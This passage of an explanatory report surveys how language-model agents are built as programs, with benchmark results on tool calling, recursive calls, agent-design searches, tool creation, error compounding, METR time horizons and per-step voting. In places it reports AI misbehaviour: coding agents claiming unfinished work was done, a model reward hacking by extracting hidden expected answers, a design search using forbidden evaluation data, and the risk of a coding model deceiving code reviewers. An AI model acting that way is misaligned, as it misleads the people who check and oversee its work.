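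In one of the two tests, GPT-4 had to work out why a payment service had run out of memory after an update. All three versions found the cause in each of ten runs. Recovering from a failure took 904 tokens with the single prompt, 1,632 with the fixed sequence and 436 with the runtime-structured program. The fixed sequence used the most tokens because it repeated every step from the failure onwards.

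The runtime-structured program saved 468 tokens per retry compared with the single prompt, but in runs without any failure it used 2,716 tokens and the single prompt used 904. A run would need almost four failures to make up the difference. Failures were so rare that Asthana and colleagues had to simulate them. Only two of 100 subtasks failed naturally in this test, and none of 40 did in the other test, which was about repairing bugs. The program compares better with the fixed sequence, since both used about the same number of tokens in normal runs.

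Retrying one step makes more sense for the invoices than these figures suggest, because it avoids rereading all 400 documents when one answer is malformed. However, a format check would accept a total of €100 where the invoice says €1,000. Developers wrote the subtasks and branching rules in this study, so it tests a kind of program but not a system's ability to write one.

The programs in the experiment were also not fully repeatable. Asthana and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero, but the number of tokens still varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 424 in the runtime-structured version. They attribute this to how the provider's servers process requests. A firm that needs to reproduce last month's report exactly should therefore store the model's answers along with the program.

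### Writing and running code piece by piece

Most tool-using agents request an action by writing a tool's name and inputs in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed using Python instead. In their system, CodeAct, the model writes a piece of Python, an interpreter runs it, and the model sees the output or error message before writing the next piece. One piece can contain a loop, so an agent could convert forty invoices from Swiss francs in one action. The code can also store a result in a variable and pass it to another tool, so the model doesn't have to copy it out.

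Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on calling tools in Python, JSON and plain text. When each task needed only one tool call, Python had a modest advantage and was the best format for eight models. They then wrote 82 harder tasks that typically needed several tools, and allowed up to ten turns for each. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of these tasks with Python, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON, and Python took it about two fewer turns on average. The open-source models solved few tasks in any format, and the best of them did slightly better with JSON.

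Developers have since trained models extensively on tool calls, so the 2024 results may no longer hold. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models and 309 requests from a standard benchmark. It used programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a script that calls the tools as Python functions. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. But the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with scripts (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%).

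Three OpenAI models caused that drop. They wrote the characters "\n" where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Without these three, the averages are 82.3% for scripts and 78.0% for JSON. Scripts therefore seem to help models that can write them correctly, but a small defect in a model's code can cancel the benefit.

Scripts were particularly useful for long lists of independent calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in a list of 70, but began to omit calls at 72 and failed completely at 100. With scripts, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit depends on the model. For 400 invoices, a script that loops over them is safer.

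Results were mixed when one call depended on another. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with scripts, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. The tools in these tests returned only the inputs they received, so the models had to work out intermediate results themselves. Patel and colleagues therefore measured whether models could write correct calls, not whether they could use a real tool's output.

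*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks with more realistic work. One simulates a software company, where agents use shared services and exchange messages with simulated colleagues. The other consists of tasks from banking, consulting and law. Two models did the same tasks with five sets of tools. Some sets had a fixed catalogue of tools, while others had a shell, a text interface that can run almost any command or program. The scores are percentages and include credit for partly completed work.

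| What the agent can use | Software company: Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 | Professional tasks: Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools, called directly | 44.9 / 45.3 | 41.1 / 39.8 |
| Fixed tools, called from a program | 52.9 / 45.1 | 40.1 / 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 / 67.1 | 48.5 / 44.6 |
| Shell and fixed tools | 67.2 / 66.3 | 47.2 / 45.5 |
| Shell and tools that the agent writes and saves | 67.1 / 66.4 | 46.9 / 45.9 |

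Programs that could call only the fixed tools used fewer tokens than direct calls in all four comparisons but did better in only one. The shell did better in all four. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the wider range of available actions, not from writing calls as code. A better set of fixed tools might have narrowed the gap, though. The software-company benchmark had no suitable tools, so Mak and colleagues made 60 themselves.

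The safest choice may therefore not be the best-performing one. To prevent the system from ever sending a payment, the firm can leave the payment function out of a fixed catalogue. A shell can run commands that nobody listed, so the firm would also have to isolate the system from the bank's payment service. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where developers can isolate it, and programs with fixed tools where security or legal rules require an approved list. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer developers the fixed-tool option.

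### Code that calls the model on parts of the input

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers often get worse before it reaches that limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, addressed this by keeping the input out of the model's context. Their method works as follows:

1. The scaffold stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and its first few characters.
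2. The model writes code to examine or divide the input. This code can call a language model on any piece, including from inside a loop.
3. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The model sees only the beginning of whatever the code prints.
4. The model continues until its code stores an answer in a variable named "Final", which the scaffold returns to the user.

An agent that has to write out each request separately can delegate only a limited number of subtasks, whereas a loop of two lines of code can start 400 calls. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described a Python session that could start another session for a subtask, but Zhang and colleagues added the step of keeping the user's input outside the model.

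The tests used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input. CodeQA contains questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers depend on several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify and count almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of entries. The table gives the scores out of 100.

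| Task and input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Python session without model calls | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first two tasks, most of the gain came from moving the input into the Python session. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could read the input from a file, it did slightly better on both tasks than the system with one level of recursive calls. Calls on pieces of the input helped much more in the OOLONG tasks, where the system had to interpret nearly all of it. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so the difference between one and three levels is uncertain.

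Matching invoices with payments also involves comparing pairs. With 400 of each, there are 160,000 possible pairs, and asking the model about every one would be far too expensive. The code should first use amounts and customer names to rule out nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues observed models doing something similar by writing code that narrowed down the text before calling a model on it.

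Costs are hard to predict. On OOLONG, the system with one level of calls cost an average of $0.43 per question, with a standard deviation of $0.85, compared with an average of $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Across the benchmarks, the median run cost less than a direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the system struggled raised the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of calls could explode, and say that researchers have done little work on guardrails. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a more restricted setup, with one level of calls and a limit of 20,000 characters on the output of each piece of code.

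More levels can also make a weaker model less reliable. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two. The model often made syntax errors, and so did the copies it started. Training may help, since Gandhi and colleagues reported that agents they had trained to delegate did so successfully up to ten levels deep.

How a system splits a task still matters when it can call itself freely. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with recursive calls, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 32.0% of the mathematics problems and 65.6% overall.

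### Searching for a better agent program

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the program and the model would work together. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) instead searches for a design by trying many. It treats a whole agent as a program and uses a language model, the "meta agent", to write new agents. For the invoices, one candidate might read every document twice and compare the results, while another might have three copies of the model vote on each doubtful payment.

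Meta Agent Search begins with an archive of known designs. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, and writes it as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It reviews the design twice to make sure the design is new. The search then runs the function on a set of validation tasks, and the meta agent can try up to five times to fix any errors. The search adds the program and its score to the archive, even if the score is poor, because a later design may build on part of the program.

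In a test with visual puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds, using 20 puzzles to score candidates and another 60 to measure the results. The best agent relied on several kinds of feedback to improve its answers. The ideas behind this feedback first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12 but did not produce high scores immediately. Hu and colleagues also reported that agents found by the search beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 percentage points in mathematics.

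*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organises the search as a tree in which each node is a complete program. A language model changes the code or prompts of an existing program, often by adding a ready-made component such as "review and revise" or "take a vote". The search runs the new program several times on validation tasks, then records the change and whether it helped, so that the model can use this record when it next modifies the same program.

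AFlow chooses which program to modify from the best candidates so far and the original blank template. The probability of choosing program i is

P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of programs to choose from, sᵢ is the score of program i and s_max is the best score. The first part gives every program the same chance, and the second favours high scores, with α setting how strongly. AFlow sets λ to 0.2, so each of five programs always has at least a 4% chance. This prevents the search from working only on variations of an early success. Across six benchmarks, the resulting programs did 5.7% better on average than hand-designed methods.

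Later studies raise doubts about how much these searches learn. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared versions of the ADAS search on four benchmarks, with three runs of each. The best starting design scored 49.0% on held-out tasks. The best agent found by the search averaged 52.2% when the meta agent saw all earlier designs, 55.9% when it saw only the seven starting designs, and 55.2% when it saw only the seven highest-scoring designs. The search did find better programs, but showing the meta agent every earlier design made it less effective.

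*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) also found that ADAS often reached its highest validation score early and then stagnated or got worse. Many of its supposedly new designs used the familiar method of generating several answers and picking the most common one. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) applied ADAS and AFlow to agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. On one navigation system, the score of AFlow's best program fell from 0.430 to 0.387 on a repeat test, and the program had also used information from the evaluation that it should not have had. On another, both methods still beat the original design after a repeat test. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the winning program needs a fresh test.

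The search may be cheap. A 20-round AFlow search cost about $44 in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). But the programs it finds may cost more to run. El and colleagues calculated how many tasks it would take for the cost per correct answer, including the search, to fall below that of the best starting design. It took about 15,000 tasks on two benchmarks, and on the other two the cost never fell that low. At 400 invoices a month, the firm would need more than three years to reach 15,000 tasks.

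### Creating new tools

Neither search changes the meta agent or gives an agent a growing set of tools. Level-two self-programming provides the growing set of tools. An influential early example was Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft. It used GPT-4 to choose a goal, write a function to achieve it, and correct the function after errors in the game. When GPT-4, in a separate call, judged that the goal had been reached, Voyager saved the function in a library with a short description. It could later find the function by its description and call it from a new one. For example, a program for mining iron could call an existing function for making a pickaxe.

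Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes tools in the middle of a task. It extends mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell, with instructions on how to write tools as small scripts. After every step, the agent also receives a short message prompting it to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help.

Some of the tools are improved versions of common commands. A standard editing command, for example, reports success even when the text it was supposed to replace does not exist, so the agent may wrongly treat the bug as fixed. Live-SWE-agent wrote an editor that prints a warning in this case. Other tools are specific to one problem, such as a script that makes a library's catalogue files readable. The need for such a tool often becomes clear only after the agent has started work, so Xia and colleagues did not ask it to write all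 its tools at the beginning.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Live-SWE-agent did better than mini-SWE-agent with all four models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. With Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 74.2% to 77.4%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of problems with Claude, against 43.6% for an agent with human-designed tools. The comparisons within each model show a small, consistent benefit, although these scores are now ordinary for newer models.

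It is less clear whether the tools themselves caused the improvement. In a test on 50 of the problems, the agent solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with the initial instructions to write tools, and 76% when it also received the message after each step. The message raised the average number of tools only from 2.9 to 3.3. Xia and colleagues think the message led to more suitable tools, but a regular reminder to review past steps might have helped even if the agent had written no tools, and the test did not separate these effects.

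The ability also depends on the model. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano solved 44% with the ordinary agent and only 14% with Live-SWE-agent. The model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Zhou and colleagues point out that Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools within the same problem, so creating them is not usually a lasting self-modification. Mak and colleagues tested lasting tools by giving agents a permanent folder and encouraging them to save tools for later tasks. In the software-company benchmark, Opus 4.8 created 21 tools and used 12 in later tasks. Saving tools did not detectably improve the agents' scores over using the shell alone. GPT-5.5's saved tools failed slightly more often than the commands it wrote from scratch.

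A strong model may be able to rewrite a short script each time it needs it instead of saving it. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), which used Live-SWE-agent's tool-writing prompt to repair security flaws, concluded that new tools mainly make an agent more efficient, while retained experience does more to raise the number of problems it can solve. The firm's currency converter would probably still be worth saving, because the accountant could check it once and every later program would convert amounts in the same way. However, any error or unsafe practice in the converter would also spread to every program that called it.

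### Plain programs instead of opaque models

If language models can write good programs, they might also write replacements for some opaque AI systems. Supporters of constructability, a 2024 proposal, want language models to build AI systems mainly from ordinary code, adding one feature or correction at a time. People and automatic tests would check each change before it was added. Early versions could still contain small neural networks for narrow jobs such as recognising a shape.

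Supporters claim this approach is safer because reviewers could understand and edit the finished system. Developers could delete a function that lets a household robot use force, for example, whereas they can't easily find and remove one ability from the weights of a large neural network. Unlike Voyager, which adds functions as it plays, a constructed system would not learn after release, and reviewers would examine all its code before anyone used it. Supporters favour many narrow systems that work together over one autonomous general system, which they consider too dangerous even if its code is readable.

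It is unclear whether this could work for difficult abilities. Supporters point to the chess program Stockfish, which played far better than any human even before it used neural networks. It also gained more than 700 Elo rating points while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has exact rules, and nobody has written comparable code for understanding language. The supporters' prototype recognised one kind of flower using a readable structure that combined small networks for parts such as petals. It was right about 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single small network.

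The safety argument also depends on who writes the code. The proposal needs a very capable coding model, which would be opaque, so developers would have to isolate it and inspect the code it produced. Supporters assumed they could ignore the possibility that the model would deliberately deceive its reviewers. Critics object that readable code can hide harmful behaviour. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent but did something malicious. Because a malicious feature can look like an honest mistake, a reviewer would have to find every bug to rule out all such features.

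Code can mislead its readers unintentionally. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents that met a stated requirement. The best averaged 19.1 points when creating an agent and 31.6 when editing an existing one. Some of the programs looked complete but did not work, and others worked on the examples the coding agent had seen but failed on new ones. The coding agents also claimed to have finished work when their own records showed they had not.

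One response is to allow only code that is easier to check. Coding standards from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, require almost every loop to have a provable upper limit on how many times it repeats, and forbid functions that call themselves. Software can check such rules automatically, but the rules would exclude Recursive Language Models and some other useful designs.

Even a program that follows these rules can do the wrong thing. Suppose the invoice program accepts any payment up to two euros short, to allow for bank fees. The line is easy to read and looks sensible. But if it applies to all 400 invoices, customers could underpay by a total of up to €800 a month without the report showing any mismatches. Whether this is a fault depends on what the firm meant by a mismatch, which its one-sentence request did not explain.

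## How errors add up over many steps

The script for a month of invoices calls the language model 440 times. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, and an error on one invoice makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. If every step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs the failures, the probability that all n steps succeed is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the 440 calls, it is about 1.2%, so the firm would get a flawless monthly report roughly once in seven years. At 99.9% accuracy per answer, the chance of a flawless report rises to 64%. To raise it to 99%, the firm would need a model that makes only about one error in 44,000 answers.

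A small gain in p can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a system completes without an error. At 99% per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, although its accuracy on single steps is less than one percentage point higher.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula underestimates the chance of success when the system notices and repairs its errors. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and the program retries the step whenever the check catches an error. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of a month without errors rises from 1.2% to 64%. Such checks are easier to find for code, which often fails with an error message, than for invoice matches.

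The formula can also overestimate reliability. The firm may not need a flawless report, and if errors are independent, it could expect about four wrong answers among the 400 invoices. But early errors can cause later ones. Matching a payment to the wrong invoice makes the correct invoice look unpaid, and one wrong exchange rate could cause errors in all forty invoices in Swiss francs.

Accuracy may also depend on how much work the model has to do, even before it makes a mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models short and long versions of the same problems and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, which had preregistered analysis plans, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on those first steps.

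The largest part of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to consult, although for one model these added only 144 tokens to the prompt. When the lists stayed the same, asking for more steps had little effect on that model and a clearer effect on the other. The drop also appeared when the steps did not depend on one another. This is a reason to give each invoice its own call, and to be careful about taking p from a test on short tasks. But Zhao's task was artificial, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real work.

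### A constant chance of failure

The steps in real work are seldom equal in size, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by how long a person needs to do it. His model assumes that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human working time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate.

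If the agent gets through each minute with probability p, it completes a task of t minutes with probability p^t. Let h be the length of task that it completes half the time. Then p^h = 1/2, and the success rate for any other length is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

So h works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Solving the equation for t gives the length that the agent can complete with reliability q:

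t = h · ln(1/q) / ln 2

If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, and it completes tasks of length h half the time, it can complete tasks of length h/3 with about 80% reliability, h/69 with 99% and h/693 with 99.9%. An agent that completes tasks lasting a 40-hour week half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

Ord's data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how often AI agents completed them. Ord found that his curve fitted these results about as well overall as METR's, although his has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two. His curve fitted better for some agents and worse for others. He did not run a formal statistical comparison,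 but said that someone should.

The fit of Ord's model was least convincing at higher reliability. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate, which he considered close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported that the task lengths for 80% success were generally four to six times shorter than those for 50%, while the model predicts that they should be three times shorter.

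People did not fit the curve well either. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written

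S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is Ord's model, and with κ below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Zhao reports that an analysis by Hamilton in 2026 put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. In the same year, Ord concluded that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. A falling hazard may sound like good news, but for a given h it makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early:

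| Reliability | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | h | h |
| 80% | h/3.1 | h/3.5 | h/6.6 |
| 90% | h/6.6 | h/8.1 | h/23 |
| 99% | h/69 | h/110 | h/1,160 |

For the agent with a half-life of one working week, the last row corresponds to 35, 22 or 2 minutes. All three figures are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support an estimate even at 95%.

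### Why the curve does not show what happens within a task

The hazard can fall in the combined results even if it is constant within every task, so a falling hazard does not mean that an agent becomes steadier as it works. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, it would complete 22% of two-hour tasks, but it actually completes 44%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

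Zhao proved the stronger result that, if METR's type of curve is flat enough, differences between tasks can produce it whether the hazard within each task is constant, falling or rising. Running each task several times helps distinguish random slips from inability, because an agent that slips at random will succeed on some attempts, while one that can't do the task will fail every time. But to learn about the hazard within a task from these runs, researchers have to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiments with shorter and longer versions of the same problem contradict the corresponding assumption for those problems.

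Tasks seem to differ a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% success rate on tasks that took people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system with a 50% success rate may therefore fail at a firm's particular job every time, in which case running it again would not help.

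### How long a task models can complete

METR calls the task length at which a model succeeds half the time its 50% time horizon. It published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article does not give the success rate for the one-week figure, but METR's headline figures are normally for 50%.

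Horizons have grown fast since early 2025. The longest in METR's original study was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. If horizons at 80% reliability are still a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%, a 50% horizon of a forty-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of between seven and ten hours. This estimate is inferred from the older ratio and has not been measured.

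The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contained few very long tasks and the model completed most of the others. METR then warned that the suite's figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite contains longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

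*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

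Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs where the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model engaged in reward hacking by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Even with an accurate horizon, the firm would not know how long it could leave the system running. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. METR's human testers also had little background knowledge of each task, much like new employees, so a skilled person who knows the project may need far less time. The main suite consists of clearly specified tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score, and models did worse on tasks that required more judgment. In the November tests,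 METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and Faisal reports that none of the evaluations was good enough to use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. According to Faisal, the horizons in Naam's comparison at 80% success were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's results gave about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. These longer figures are not METR measurements, and the two sets of figures are based on different kinds of tasks. The comparison is still a good reason not to expect a benchmark horizon to hold in an ordinary workplace.

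METR's definition of a task matters most for the invoices, because it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The monthly reconciliation is mostly a few minutes of work repeated 400 times. Each match could be easy for a model with a week-long horizon, and the model could still have little chance of getting all 400 right.

### Voting on each step

Asking for each answer more than once can make many small steps reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

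Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. It samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other, accepts that answer and goes on to the next move. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received w votes, the votes in that order have probability

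p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

Swapping right and wrong votes gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the error rate per step is

e = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At p = 0.99 the odds for a single vote are 99 to 1, and each additional vote of lead multiplies them by 99:

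| Lead required | Error rate per step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| k = 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| k = 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| k = 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes on average, because the votes rarely disagree. The method uses little compute for the reliability it adds, and the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

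Small steps are essential to this, because independent answers would seldom match from beginning to end if each call had to produce a long run of moves. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost about 23,000 times as much as asking for one, with p = 0.99 and the same k.

In the actual run, GPT-4.1-mini made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with k = 3. The 34% in the table assumes a model that is right 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini was right more often than that. A 95% chance of success at k = 3 required an error rate below about 0.36%, and earlier tests on a sample of steps had indicated that the model met this limit. Meyerson and colleagues could run those tests easily because they already knew the right answer to every step.

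They also gave the model a strategy that works for any even number of disks. Every prompt contained this strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to apply the strategy once and write down the new position. The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as a step. They described the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not of finding one. They noted that models most often suggest this same strategy when given none, but the million-step run did not depend on their doing so.

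A short program can solve the puzzle without calling a model, and a level-one system should write one. Voting is more useful for steps that code can't handle easily, such as reading an invoice or interpreting a payment reference. If the 440 calls in the invoice script had independent errors and p = 0.99, requiring a two-vote lead would raise the chance of a flawless month from 1.2% to 96%, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise it to 99.95%.

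### When the votes share an error

Those figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose an invoice shows both a full price and a lower price for early payment, and the model picks the wrong one 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, only 2%. Voting selects the answer that the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse.

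Average accuracy can hide such cases. A model that reads each of the 400 invoices correctly 99% of the time has the same average accuracy as one that always reads 396 correctly and always misreads the other four. Voting almost eliminates the first model's errors but leaves all four of the second model's, whatever the value of k.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their very uniform task. Two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on 10,000 random steps had no errors in common. But over the full million steps, when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would explain. One step needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer had a sufficient lead.

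To remedy this, they discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again. In answers longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. These answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where both votes were wrong.

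This filter would not catch the misread invoice, because a wrong price can be short and correctly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, which helps if the variants fail on different inputs. It would help much less if the prompt itself caused the error, for example by asking for "the amount" without mentioning tax. All the votes might then be for the same wrong figure, and the program would accept it, because voting only compares the answers with one another.

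## Checking the program against what was asked

To find errors that all the votes share, the firm has to compare the program with something outside the model. It can run the program on past invoices whose payments the accountant has already confirmed. Or it can write down exactly what the program must do and ask for a proof that the program does it.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose the accountant draws n past invoices at random and the program handles every one correctly. If the program fails on a share f of all invoices, the probability of this result is

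(1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of getting n invoices right in a row is about 5% when the failure rate f is 3/n, and smaller for any higher failure rate. By this "rule of three", statisticians say with 95% confidence after n correct invoices that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 correct invoices the limit is 1%, so the program could still average up to four errors in a month of 400 invoices. The firm needs 1,200 correct invoices to show that the program makes less than one error a month on average. A 99% chance of a flawless month requires a failure rate of about one in 40,000, and showing that by testing would take 120,000 invoices confirmed correct, or 25 years of business.

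The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the invoices the program will process later, which may not be true if a new bank format appears. It also assumes that nobody fitted the program to the tests, but a system that writes its own programs can easily fit them to the tests.

If the system can see the tests, it can store the answers in the program. For example, a program that looks up payments in a table of the 300 invoices used in the tests will pass them all but fail on any new invoice. If the system chooses the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding of the task in them. If it wrongly takes "the amount" to mean the figure before tax, both the program and the tests will use that figure, and the program will pass.

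Choosing among many programs by their test results can let a faulty one through, even when the system never sees a test. A program that gets 5% of invoices wrong has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 random tests. If the system writes 50 such programs that fail on different invoices, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. For m programs written before anyone looks at the tests, the 95% upper limit on the error rate of a program that passes all n tests rises from 3/n to ln(20m)/n, or about 6.9/n for 50 programs. This correction fails if the system reads each failure and rewrites the program to remove it, because every new version then depends on the tests. The firm needs a separate set of tests that the system never sees, and should use them only once.

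### Long programs that pass their tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests to measure how far visible ones overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a reader for JSON files, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is

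Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

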